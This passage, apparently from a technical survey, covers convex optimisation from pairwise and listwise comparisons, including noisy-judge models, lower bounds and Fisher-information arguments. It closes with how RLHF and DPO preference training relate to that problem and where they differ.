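Once constants and logarithms are included, the simplest method needs the fewest comparisons, even though acceleration saves a factor of 100 over normalised descent by rate alone. The accelerated method is allotted about 199,000 comparisons per step, and the plane search uses 86% of them. Some of the accelerated method's total is due to conservative settings in the proof, which requires 1,000 steps where the exact version needs 142. In very high dimensions, most comparisons go to estimating directions, and acceleration needs fewer overall even with these settings. For d = 100,000 and A = 10⁶, it needs at most 37 billion comparisons, against 157 billion for random steps.

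The accelerated method also needs comparisons between very close values. At A = 100, the plane search has to get within about 5 × 10⁻²³ LR² of the lowest value in its disc, a tolerance about 10²⁰ times smaller than ε, the final error the learner accepts. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a program may be unable to tell such values apart, and a person could not. The guarantee fails altogether if the judge's answers become coin flips near a tie (section 6).

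Some of the comparisons involve points very far from the starting point. At A = 100, the first ray search begins about 800R away, although a minimiser lies within R. The result settles how many comparisons are enough in principle, but the published method is not practical, because an optician, for example, could not offer lenses that extreme.

### What this means for multiway queries

Saha and colleagues left open whether a lower bound of Ω(d/ε) holds for smooth convex functions without strong convexity. With L and R fixed, d/ε is proportional to dA, so such a bound would have meant that their pairwise rate was the best possible. The accelerated method rules out this bound, because Õ(d√A) is smaller than dA once √A exceeds the logarithmic factors.

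Earlier results had already ruled out the bound for very accurate answers. The 2021 paper *Smooth Convex Optimization using Sub-Zeroth-Order Oracles* gave an ellipsoid method that needs Õ(d⁴) comparisons on a bounded domain, which is less than dA once A is well above d³. Cutting-plane methods lowered this threshold for A to about d. The accelerated method rules out the bound for nearly all smaller values of A, provided the learner may ask about distant points.

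Whether the corresponding lower bound for multiway queries, Ω(d/(ε log m)), holds was also an open question. It fails for ordinary list lengths, because a learner who may ask about m points can always ask about just two. The multiway method of section 3 needs O(dA/log m) queries, so it loses its advantage over other methods at high accuracy. At A = 10⁴, ignoring constants and other logarithms, it would need lists of 2¹⁰⁰ points (log₂ m = 100) to match accelerated pairwise comparisons.

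A faster method might combine acceleration with multiway queries. One way is to speed up the bisections in the direction estimate, though this only reduces a logarithmic factor that Õ(d√A) already leaves out. To find the ratio of two coordinates of the gradient, the learner could show 16 nearby points spread over an arc around the current point. The winner would narrow the range of possible directions to about a sixteenth, so one query would replace four comparisons.

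The known lower bounds leave room for a much larger gain. A learner with exact values can answer a multiway query by evaluating f at all m points, so T multiway queries cost at most mT values. The bound of Dorn and colleagues then gives

T ≥ (d/(4096m)) · min{d, √A},

which is smaller than the bound for values by a factor of m. For d = 1,000, A = 10⁴ and m = 16, and again leaving out constants and logarithms, pairwise comparisons already achieve 100,000 queries and this bound requires 6,250. A gain of log₂ m would correspond to 25,000.

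An answer that picks one of 16 points carries at most four bits, so it seems unlikely to be as informative as 16 exact values. The proof cannot use this limit, because it counts equations rather than bits, and a single exact value can contain any number of bits. The counting argument in section 3 uses the limit, but its bound is too weak without strong convexity. It is still unknown whether log m is the largest possible gain for all smooth convex functions, as it is for strongly convex ones with a fixed ratio L/μ.

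## What happens when the answers are noisy?

The methods so far assume a judge who always names the better point, however close the two values are. Real judges make mistakes, especially when the options are hard to tell apart. A patient comparing two almost identical lenses, for example, chooses almost at random. This is a serious problem for a learner that mostly compares points close together.

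### Three models of the judge

Chen and colleagues distinguish three models of the judge. An exact judge is always right. A judge with a fixed error rate is wrong with probability ν, which is below 1/2 and doesn't depend on the gap between the two values. In the third model, which they call smooth, the chance of a correct answer is 1/2 at a tie and rises gradually with the gap.

The best-known smooth model is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. The probability that the judge prefers x to y is

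1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g = f(y) − f(x).

This is the logistic function of g. If the utility of a point is minus its value of f, then g is the difference in utility. Such a judge is right 95% of the time when g is 3 and 73% of the time when g is 1.

In the Thurstone model, the judge forms an impression of each option, equal to its value plus a random error, and picks the option with the better impression. The errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each question gets new ones. The difference between two errors has standard deviation σ√2, so the chance of a correct answer is the probability that a standard normal draw is below g/(σ√2). With σ = 1.13, the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models are almost indistinguishable. Their curves have the same slope at a tie, and at a gap of 2 the chance of a correct answer is 89.5% under Thurstone and 88.1% under Bradley–Terry.

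The scale of f matters under both models. Multiplying f by 5 turns a gap of 0.2 into a gap of 1, and a Bradley–Terry judge then answers correctly 73% of the time instead of 55%. The relative accuracy A = LR²/ε stays the same, so A alone no longer measures how difficult a problem is.

### Majority votes

A learner can repair a fixed error rate by asking the same question many times and taking the majority answer. Out of n answers, the number of correct ones exceeds n/2 by n(1/2 − ν) on average, and it typically varies by √(nν(1 − ν)), which is at most √n/2. The majority is reliable once the average excess is well above the variation, which requires n to be proportional to

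1/(1/2 − ν)².

If each answer is wrong with probability ν, the majority of n answers is right 95% of the time when n is about 2.7ν(1 − ν)/(1/2 − ν)². That is 15 answers for an error rate of 30%, 65 for 40%, and 268 for 45%.

A longer search needs more reliable majorities because there are more comparisons that can go wrong, but the number of votes needed per comparison grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. In the running example (d = 100, A = 200), the method of section 2 makes 31,400 comparisons. With an error rate of 30%, 167 votes per comparison are enough for a 95% chance that every majority is right.

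Saha and colleagues use this repair to extend their batched and multiway methods to noisy answers. In their noisy multiway model, the judge names the true winner with probability 1 − ν, however long the list is and however close the points are. Repeating each query multiplies the number of queries by 1/(1/2 − ν)², apart from logarithms, and the gain of log m survives. (Their text at one point gives the number of repeats as 1/ν². This must be a slip, since the most accurate judges would then need the most repeats.)

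The random steps of section 2 don't need most of the votes. If every answer is wrong with the same probability ν, the average of su is multiplied by 1 − 2ν but still points along the gradient. The learner can take shorter steps, and 1/(1 − 2ν)² times as many. With an error rate of 30%, this raises the 15,700 steps of the running example to 98,000. Only the comparisons that keep track of the best point still need votes, because a single wrong answer can make the learner replace a good point with a worse one.

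### The cost of a near tie

Majority votes also work for a Bradley–Terry judge, but the price depends on the gap.

| Gap in utility | Correct answers | Answers for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 108,000 |
| 0.001 | 50.025% | 10.8 million |

Near a tie, the chance of a correct answer is about 1/2 + g/4, where g is the gap between the two options. If the gap is ten times smaller, a majority vote therefore needs 100 times as many answers to be equally reliable.

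The methods for exact answers produce extremely small gaps, because they rely on a small spacing γ. The multiway theorem of Saha and colleagues, for m = 2, sets

γ = √2 ε^(3/2) / (960 √(ln 480) d^(3/2)),

with the smoothness constant and the bound on the starting distance both equal to 1. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01 this is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. For lists of 16 points it is eight times smaller.

Under these assumptions the gradient's length is at most 1, so the values at w + γu and w − γu typically differ by 10⁻¹⁰ or less. A Bradley–Terry judge would have to answer the same comparison more than 10²¹ times to give a reliable majority. The learner therefore has to choose points that are further apart, but then the curvature of f distorts the answers.

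### The noise exponent

Jamieson and colleagues describe the judge's behaviour near a tie with a single number, here called the noise exponent p. For small gaps g, the chance of a correct answer is at least

1/2 + μg^p

for some constant μ > 0. A fixed error rate corresponds to p = 0. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone noise both have p = 1, because their curves are close to straight lines near a tie. Jamieson and colleagues show that values between 0 and 1 are also possible. They arise when the errors in the judge's impressions have a sharply peaked distribution, so that most errors are tiny and a few are large. Such a judge gets more of the close calls right.

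For strongly convex smooth functions, Jamieson and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least on the order of

d/ε^(2p)

comparisons if p > 0, and d log(1/ε) if p = 0. With Bradley–Terry noise, one more correct decimal place therefore costs 100 times as many comparisons. With a fixed error rate, it adds only a number proportional to d.

The proof uses at least 2^(d/8) round bowls, whose minima lie at corners of a small d-dimensional cube. Inside the cube, the values of any two bowls differ by order ε, so the probability of any given answer differs by at most order ε^p. The information in an answer is proportional to the square of this difference, ε^(2p), and the learner needs about d/8 bits to identify the right bowl.

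The proof allows the learner to query only inside this cube, which shrinks as the required accuracy increases. If the learner could compare distant points on the same bowls, the gaps would vary with the candidate by an amount of order √ε instead of ε, which is much easier to detect. However, *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit* (Kumagai, 2017) also supports the rate for p = 1. It studies smooth noise and strongly convex functions on a bounded set. After T comparisons, its method has an error of order √(log T/T), so it needs about 1/ε² comparisons, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The paper also derives a lower bound that makes this rate nearly optimal.

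The coordinate search of Jamieson and colleagues works even when p is unknown. It takes about d^(2p+1)/ε^(2p) comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, or d³/ε² for p = 1. This matches their lower bound in its dependence on ε but not on d.

Noisy scores would not improve the dependence on ε. Jamieson and colleagues prove that a learner who sees each function value with a random error of fixed variance also needs at least on the order of d/ε² queries. With noisy gradients, the number of queries grows only like 1/ε for strongly convex functions.

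### Random steps with a noisy judge

Coordinate searches can fail without strong convexity, so *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2025) returns to the random-direction method of section 2 and changes only its settings and analysis.

The gap between w + γu and w − γu is about 2γ‖∇f(w)‖ times the size of ⟨n, u⟩, where n is the normalised gradient. If the judge has noise exponent p, the average answer has the correct sign and a size proportional to the gap to the power p. Averaging su over all directions and answers then gives a vector proportional to

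‖∇f(w)‖^(p−1) ∇f(w),

which Saha, Koren and Mansour call the scaled gradient. For p = 0 it is the normalised gradient of section 2, and for p = 1 it is the ordinary gradient. With Bradley–Terry noise, the average step thus shrinks where the slope is gentle, as it does in ordinary gradient descent. This does not help the learner, because each individual step is as long as ever and a larger share of it is random.

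For p ≥ 1 and smooth convex functions, Saha, Koren and Mansour prove a bound of order

d^(2p+1)/ε^(4p).

The exponent 4p comes from the size of the gap. While f(w) is more than ε above the minimum, convexity guarantees only that the gradient has length at least ε/R. The proof also uses a spacing γ proportional to ε to limit the effect of curvature. The gap is then of order ε², so the judge's advantage over random guessing is of order ε^(2p), and the number of comparisons grows with the inverse square of that advantage.

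Under strong convexity, a point whose value is ε above the minimum has a gradient of length at least of order √ε. The spacing can also be of order √ε, so the gap is of order ε. With restarts like those in section 2, the bound improves to d^(2p+1)/ε^(2p), which has the same powers of d and ε as the bound for the coordinate search.

If the judge treats both options alike and its curve has a power series at zero, the series contains only odd powers. The exponent is then 1 unless the curve is flat at a tie. If it is flat there, the exponent is at least 3 and the general bound is 1/ε¹² or worse.

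For Bradley–Terry noise, Saha, Koren and Mansour improve the general bound of d³/ε⁴ to a rate of d²LR²/ε³. When the average answer is proportional to the gap, the average of su points exactly along the gradient of a smoothed version of f, whose value at each point is the average of f over a ball of radius γ around it. Smoothing a convex function raises it by at most Lγ²/2, so the learner can use a spacing of order √(ε/L), which is much wider than one proportional to ε.

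Repeating the progress calculation of section 2 with this average step gives about 3.4d²LR²/ε³ comparisons. In the running example, with L = 2, R = 3 and ε = 0.09, this is about 830 million, compared with 15,700 for an exact judge. The spacing is about 0.17. Multiplying f by five gives L = 10 and ε = 0.45. A is still 200, but the count falls to 33 million because the differences are larger and easier for the judge to see.

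### What noise reveals about the gradient

Unlike exact answers, noisy answers also give the learner information about the length of the gradient. Under smooth noise, how often the judge prefers one point to another depends on the difference in f between them, which depends on how steep f is.

In the earlier example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 2x₂², the gradient has length 13 when the learner is at (2.5, −3). A Bradley–Terry judge there prefers a point 0.01 further downhill 53.2% of the time. At (1.25, −1.5) the gradient is half as long, and the judge prefers a point 0.01 further downhill only 51.6% of the time.

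Chen and colleagues define the comparison gradient G(x), which describes how quickly the judge's probabilities move away from 1/2 as the second point moves away from x. They show that

G(x) = c∇f(x),

where c is the slope of the judge's curve at a tie. For the Bradley–Terry model above, c = 1/4. The factor c is the same everywhere, so G shows how the lengths of gradients at different points compare. A learner who doesn't know c cannot find their absolute lengths, because a function 2f with a judge half as sensitive produces exactly the same probabilities as f with the original judge.

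To estimate G(x), the learner draws a random direction u and compares x with x + hu for some spacing h. The estimate from one comparison is +du/(2h) if x wins and −du/(2h) if x + hu wins. These estimates are very noisy, so the learner averages many of them. With d = 100 and h = 0.1, each estimate has length 500, while G(x) in the example above has length about 3.

The spacing has two opposing effects. Curvature causes an error in the average that is proportional to h, and this error remains however many comparisons the learner makes. The variance of a single estimate is about d²/(4h²), so a narrow spacing requires more comparisons. For a mean squared error of ξ², h must be of order ξ and the number of comparisons of order

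d²/ξ⁴.

If the curvature of f also changes smoothly, the error in the average is only of order h². The spacing h can then be of order √ξ, and d²/ξ³ comparisons are enough.

Chen and colleagues prove that no comparison-based method can improve on these powers of d and ξ, even when the learner knows the judge's curve exactly. The hard functions in their proof look linear near x but flatten out further away, so the learner can't get clearer answers by comparing distant points. The upper bounds also depend on the length of the gradient. Some such dependence is unavoidable because T answers have only 2^T possible outcomes, too few to identify a gradient of unlimited length.

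Finding the direction alone from exact answers takes on the order of d log(1/ξ) comparisons. With d = 100 and ξ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is about 330, compared with 10 million or 100 million for the comparison gradient. Halving the error adds about 100 comparisons when the answers are exact and multiplies the number by 8 or 16 when they are noisy.

The estimator also gives a descent method that does not require the function to be convex. Chen and colleagues show that the method reaches a point where G has length at most ξ after on the order of d²/ξ⁶ comparisons on average, or d²/ξ⁵ if the curvature changes smoothly.

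### Noisy choices from a list

The standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists is the Plackett–Luce model. If the options have utilities a₁, …, a_m, the judge picks option i as the best with probability

e^(aᵢ) / (e^(a₁) + … + e^(a_m)).

To produce a ranking, the judge removes the winner, picks the next option from the rest by the same rule, and so on. The rule for choosing only the winner is also called the multinomial logit model, and with two options it is the Bradley–Terry model.

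An option whose utility is 1 higher than that of every other option wins 73% of the time in a pair but only 48% in a list of four. In both cases it is 2.7 times as likely to win as any particular rival, because the ratio of two options' chances doesn't depend on the other options. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Chen, Li and Mao (2017), in *A Nearly Instance Optimal Algorithm for Top-k Ranking*, explain how noisy impressions can produce these probabilities. As in the Thurstone model, the judge adds a random error to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest total. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer right tail than a normal distribution.

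Three groups of researchers asked whether lists help under this model. All three studied finite collections of N items instead of convex functions, so the learner tries to find good items by choosing which lists to show.

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, look for one near-best item. An item qualifies if it would beat the true best item with a probability above 1/2 − τ, and the learner may fail with probability δ. They prove that when the judge names only the winner of each list, the learner needs at least on the order of

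(N/τ²) ln(1/δ)

queries in the worst case. The list length does not appear in this bound, and pairs already achieve it up to a constant factor. The judge can do better by returning the best k items in order, which lowers the bound by a factor of k.

In *PAC Ranking from Pairwise and Listwise Queries*, Ren, Liu and Shroff (2018) study how to find a set of top items and how to rank all N items. They assume that the values of e^(aᵢ) differ by at most a constant factor, so even the worst item has some chance of beating the best. For a full ranking with tolerance τ on the e^(aᵢ) scale, they prove a lower bound of order (N/τ²) log(N/δ). Neither this bound nor their bound for the top items depends on the list length. They conclude that winners from longer lists can reduce the number of queries by at most a constant factor. In their simulations, the number did fall as the lists grew longer.

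Chen, Li and Mao bound the number of queries for each particular set of utilities, not just the worst case, and their upper and lower bounds match apart from logarithmic factors. The list length m appears only in the term N/m, which arises because the learner has to show every item at least once. The other terms measure how hard it is to separate the top items from the rest. Longer lists therefore reduce the number of queries significantly only when the problem is so easy that N/m is the largest term. Because the bounds omit logarithmic factors, they do not rule out a gain of log m on their own, but Saha and Gopalan's result rules it out for their worst case.

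*From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) shows a similar pattern. It gives a method whose number of queries is proportional to the average of the m largest values of e^(aᵢ). Relative to the best item's value, this average is close to 1 when the top items are nearly tied, and longer lists then bring no benefit. It is close to 1/m when one item is far better than all the others.

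### Why near ties cancel the gain

Saha and Gopalan explain their result as a balance between two effects. A longer list tests more items at once, but a good item is chosen less often because it has more competition.

Fisher information measures how much a random answer reveals about an unknown number. For an event with probability P, it is the square of the rate at which P changes with that number, divided by P(1 − P), the variance of the outcome. The number of answers needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the Fisher information.

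Suppose all m options are nearly tied, so each wins with a probability of about 1/m. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the rate at which option i's chance of winning changes with its utility aᵢ is P(1 − P). The Fisher information about aᵢ is therefore also P(1 − P), or

(1/m)(1 − 1/m).

In a pair this is 0.25. In a list of 16 it is 0.059, so the answer reveals less than a quarter as much about any one option. But the list covers 16 options instead of two. Adding up the information about all of them gives 1 − 1/m, which is 0.94 for the list and 0.5 for the pair. The list therefore provides

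2(1 − 1/m)

times as much information as the pair. This factor is 1.5 for four options and 1.875 for 16, and it never exceeds 2.

The same factor applies to a learner that shows m random points w + γuᵢ to estimate the gradient. The Fisher information about the gradient, summed over all d coordinates, is the average squared distance of the points from their mean. For m independent random directions, this averages γ²(1 − 1/m), which is γ²/2 when m = 2.

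A better choice of pair removes even this advantage. The opposite points w + γu and w − γu, used since section 2, both lie at distance γ from their mean, so comparing them provides total information γ² about the gradient. No list of points within distance γ of w can have a larger average squared distance from its mean. The winner of a longer list therefore provides no more total information than one well-chosen pair if the options are nearly tied and the judge follows the Plackett–Luce model.

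Saha and Gopalan also offer the informal explanation that the winner of m options gives at most log₂ m bits, which is not much more than a pair gives. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same limit allows the log m gain in section 3. The winner of 16 nearly tied options takes about four bits to write down, but almost all of that information reflects the judge's random error rather than f.

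### Why the log m theorem still holds

Saha and colleagues point out that their log m theorem does not contradict these negative results, because it assumes a judge that names the true winner every time, or at least more than half the time, even when the options are almost equally good. A Plackett–Luce judge does this only if the best option is far ahead. To win half the time against 15 rivals that are as good as one another, an option needs a lead of ln 15, or about 2.7. With the same lead, it would beat a single rival 94% of the time.

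The running example with Bradley–Terry noise does not produce gaps that large. The gradient is never longer than LR = 6, so with a spacing of 0.17 the two opposite points typically differ in f by less than 0.17, and the judge is right at most about 54% of the time on a typical question. The options are nearly tied from the start of the search and get closer as the slope flattens. If f were much larger relative to the noise, the early comparisons would be nearly exact, and longer lists could help until the learner approached the minimum.

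The limit of 2 also depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose the errors in the judge's impressions are normal, as in the Thurstone model, with standard deviation 1. Near a tie, raising one option's utility by a small amount t raises its chance of winning by tE_m/m, where E_m is the average of the largest of m standard normal draws. Under the Plackett–Luce model, 1 − 1/m replaces the factor E_m. It never exceeds 1, whereas E_m grows roughly like √(2 ln m). The information depends on the square of this factor, so with normal errors the gain from longer lists is again logarithmic.

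| Points in the list | Information relative to a random pair, Gumbel errors (Plackett–Luce) | Information relative to a random pair, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

The difference comes from the largest errors. With normal errors, the highest few draws lie closer together as the list grows, so a small advantage in utility decides the winner more often. With Gumbel errors, the typical gap between the two highest draws is the same for a list of 100 as for a list of ten. Pairwise comparisons hardly distinguish the two kinds of noise, because the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone curves almost coincide. A good fit to pairwise answers is therefore weak evidence about whether longer lists would help with the same judge.

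## How does training on human preferences resemble this problem, and where does it differ?

Developers train many language models on people's choices between possible answers, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As in the eye test, the judge says which option is better but gives no score. However, developers use these choices differently from how the methods in the previous sections use them.

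### From choices to a trained model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual procedure. It starts from a language model that has already learned from good example answers. For a given prompt, this model produces each possible answer a with some probability π₀(a). The developer then

1. samples two answers to each of many prompts from the starting model;
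2. asks people which answer they prefer;
3. fits a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r(a);
4. trains a copy of the starting model, called the policy, to give answers with high scores.

Step 3 assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model of section 6, with the score as the utility. If the winning answer scores g more than the losing one, the loss for that pair is ln(1 + e^(−g)). The loss is 0.31 if the winner scores 1 more than the loser and 1.31 if it scores 1 less. Reducing the total loss therefore pushes the scores of winners above those of losers.

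In step 4, the policy gives answer a with probability π(a), and training maximises the average of

r(a) − β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)).

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The number β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards answers unlike any that people have judged, where the scores are unreliable.

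### Skipping the reward model

For any given scores, the best policy in step 4 has a simple formula:

π(a) = π₀(a) e^(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives two possible answers equally often and one scores 1 more than the other. With β = 0.5, the better answer becomes e² or 7.4 times as likely as the other, so the best policy gives it 88% of the time.

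Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula round to calculate scores from probabilities. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) + β ln Z. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The gap between a winner a and a loser b is

g = β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β ln(π(b)/π₀(b)).

In the example, the probabilities of 88% and 12% give back g = 1. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), puts this g into the loss ln(1 + e^(−g)) and adjusts the policy's parameters directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each pair's weight in the update is 1/(1 + e^g), which is 0.73 if the policy orders the pair wrongly by 1 (g = −1) and 0.007 if it orders the pair correctly by 5 (g = 5).

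With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO performed at least as well as RLHF at controlling the sentiment of texts, summarising and holding a dialogue. DPO makes the same assumption about people's choices as RLHF, so most of what follows applies to both.

### Matching the parts

The closest match to the optimisation problem treats the policy's parameters as the point.

| Optimisation problem | Preference-based training |
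|---|---|
| Point | The parameters of the policy |
| Dimension d | The number of parameters, often billions |
| Function f | Minus the average quality of the policy's answers |
| Comparison query | Which of two answers to this prompt is better? |
| Noise | Inconsistent judges, and the luck of which prompt, rater and answers come up |

The two problems match poorly in the query row, because people compare answers, not parameter settings. The random-direction method of section 2 would require a judge to compare two slightly different models. In RLHF, both answers usually come from the same model, so the choice gives no direct evidence about which parameters are better. Taking one answer from each of two slightly different models would help little, since the models would produce almost the same range of answers and the better answer would usually come from one or the other by chance.

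The developer instead learns what makes an answer good and then calculates how to adjust the parameters. This is possible because the developer can compute how each parameter affects the probability of any answer. In the earlier sections, the learner knew only the general shape of f and the answers to queries. The lower bounds proportional to d assume this, so they do not show that a model with billions of parameters needs billions of labels.

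A reward model can score answers to prompts that no one has judged, so each training step does not need a new label. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained reward models on only 10,000 pairs each by fitting a final layer on top of a fixed 8-billion-parameter language model. The reward models' predictions matched between 74% and 82% of the test labels, which came from another reward model.

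The agreement depended on which dataset the 10,000 training pairs came from. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions, and training on other UltraFeedback pairs gave the highest agreement. Training on two safety datasets gave 74% and 75%, and training on SHP gave 78%. The safety datasets had larger gaps in score than SHP, which should make pairs easier to order, but they scored much lower on "connectivity", a measure of how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test.

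Coverage matters because developers often collect the labels in advance. The methods in sections 2 to 5 choose new questions based on earlier answers, whereas a fixed dataset is one very large batched query. The dataset can guide many training steps only if its patterns also hold for the responses that the policy produces later.

The shape of the function also differs. The objective in step 4 has no poor local optima as a function of the probabilities π(a), because the average score is linear in them and the penalty is convex. But training adjusts the network's parameters, which affect the probabilities in a complicated way, and the problem is not convex in those parameters. The convex bounds therefore don't apply, and the non-convex results of sections 4 and 6 guarantee only a point with a small gradient.

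### Why the fit needs inconsistent answers

If everyone always prefers answer a to answer b, the loss ln(1 + e^(−g)) keeps falling as g, the gap between their scores, grows, so no finite gap is best. If 73% of the choices favour a, the best gap is 1. The fit can recover the size of a preference only because people are inconsistent near a tie. Section 6 described the same effect for the length of the gradient.

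The size of the differences in reward matters more in preference training than in the original problem. Multiplying f by 5 doesn't move its minimum, but the best policy depends on r(a)/β. In the example with two answers, a gap of 0.2 instead of 1 would reduce the better answer's share from 88% to 60%. Size also matters because training has to weigh an improvement on one prompt against a loss on another.

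Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that Bradley–Terry scores are a poor guide to how much better one answer is than another. Most datasets contain only one choice for each pair, which cannot show how often people would choose each answer. Even the true frequencies can mislead. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to one with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two improvements get equally large differences in score.

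They therefore asked five people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers said this took 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. The test favours the first model because it was trained on amounts, but it shows that the amounts contain information the Bradley–Terry fit misses.

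### When raters or prompts pull in different directions

Section 2 described two options for which exact comparisons cannot show which has the lower average loss when f varies from one comparison to the next. Chen and colleagues show that even the direction of the average gradient can be impossible to find.

Suppose a model has one parameter, z, and a larger z makes its answers longer. Each comparison goes to one of two raters at random. Their losses could be 3z and −z (case 1) or z and −3z (case 2).

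| | Rater 1's loss | Rater 2's loss | Average loss | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 3z | −z | z | Shorter answers |
| Second case | z | −3z | −z | Longer answers |

In both cases, rater 1 always chooses the smaller z and rater 2 always chooses the larger one. Exact comparisons therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, even if the learner knows which rater gave each answer. Any method that guesses the direction must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. The same holds if 1 and 2 are prompts instead of raters.

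The learner doesn't know how strongly each rater cares, but noisy answers can reveal this. Under Bradley–Terry noise, when raters choose between z = 0 and z = 0.1, an average of 47.5% of answers favour z = 0.1 in the first case and 52.5% in the second. About 1,100 answers are enough to tell with 95% reliability which option is better on average. Chen and colleagues prove that, for smooth noise in general, the average answer reveals the direction of the average gradient, provided every rater's curve has the same slope at a tie.

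Comparisons cannot confirm that the slopes are equal because stronger preferences and lower sensitivity can cancel out, as in section 6. A method that averages preferences this way measures each person's strength of preference relative to the noise in their own choices.

The options must also be close together. Suppose z is the length of an answer, and 60% of people have the loss −z while 40% have the loss 3z. The average loss is 0.6z, so shorter answers are better on average, but the share of people who choose longer answers depends on how far apart the options are.

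| Choice between z = 0 and | Share choosing the larger z |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.5% |
| 1 | 45.8% |
| 2 | 52.9% |
| 5 | 59.6% |

When the options are far apart, nearly everyone consistently chooses the one they prefer, so the result depends on how many people prefer each option and not on how strongly they prefer it. A majority with mild preferences then outvotes a minority with strong ones. This is a concern for preference training because whole answers to a prompt often differ by more than the tiny steps of an optimiser.

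Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility such a method can lose. They call the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility actually achieved the distortion, and take the worst case over all populations. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number b, which multiplies the differences, sets how decisively people choose. If each person answers one question, every method has a distortion of at least

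(b/2)(1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)).

When b is close to 0, every choice is nearly a tie and the bound is close to 1, which means no loss. When b = 5, the bound is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than 40% of the best possible average. The problem comes from pooling different people's answers. If a single person answered each question many times, a Bradley–Terry fit would recover that person's utilities, apart from a constant.

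For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues prove a worse bound, about b when b is large. The distortion can grow exponentially with b when the policy must stay close to the starting model. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF as a decent way to raise average utility. They limit the size of the rewards and focus on the mismatch between the answers in the training data and those the model gave before RLHF.

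Whitfill and Slocum show that the difficulty arises even for a single developer who has consistent preferences and wants the best model across many prompts. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another makes two improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two prompts out of three. They prove that no method that uses only such wins and losses can always pick the model the developer would prefer. The trade-offs also arise in practice. During one DPO run, the overall loss fell, but the loss rose on 27 of the 100 validation examples they tracked.

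Adding more raters reduces only some kinds of error. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) assume one ideal judge and M sources that each deviate from it. Each source's choice probabilities deviate from the judge's by a total of at most ω over K rounds. The best possible total shortfall in performance is then of order √(K/M) + ω, apart from logarithmic factors. Over 10,000 rounds, going from one source to 100 cuts the first term from 100 to 10 but leaves ω unchanged. This model treats disagreement as error, whereas in the two-rater example both raters are right about their own preferences.

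### What the fit recovers when Bradley–Terry is false

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. If all pairs are equally common in the data, a Bradley–Terry fit gives the following probabilities.

| Pair | Actually prefer the first | Fitted model |
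|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |

The fitted model ranks red above blue, although three of the five people prefer blue, because each colour has a single score and the fit has to match each colour's total number of wins: seven for red, six for blue and two for green. Social choice theorists call ranking by total wins the Borda count. Whether the result is a mistake depends on the aim. Blue has the most first choices, but two people like it least, and nobody likes red least.

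Pukdee and colleagues explain that, in general, the expected loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over all pairs, of the KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the fitted ones. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities, with common pairs counting most.

The weights can change the winner. If the choice between red and blue appears twice as often as each of the other two, red and blue get equal scores. If it appears more often than that, blue wins, even though no one's preferences have changed. When the Bradley–Terry model is true and flexible enough to fit, the mix of questions affects how quickly the learner finds the right probabilities, but not which probabilities it finds for the pairs in the data.

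The model holds only if the odds multiply along a chain. In the colour example, the odds are 2 to 3 for red against blue and 3 to 2 for blue against green. Multiplying them predicts a tie between red and green, but everyone prefers red to green. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, point to a more extreme failure. If most people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no set of scores can reproduce the majority's choices, because scores always put the options in an order.

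Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model holds if the data are generated so that, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers are drawn independently from two separate sources. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winners' source to its probability under the losers' source. Creating the winner by editing the loser breaks the independence, so the fit may be less trustworthy for such pairs.

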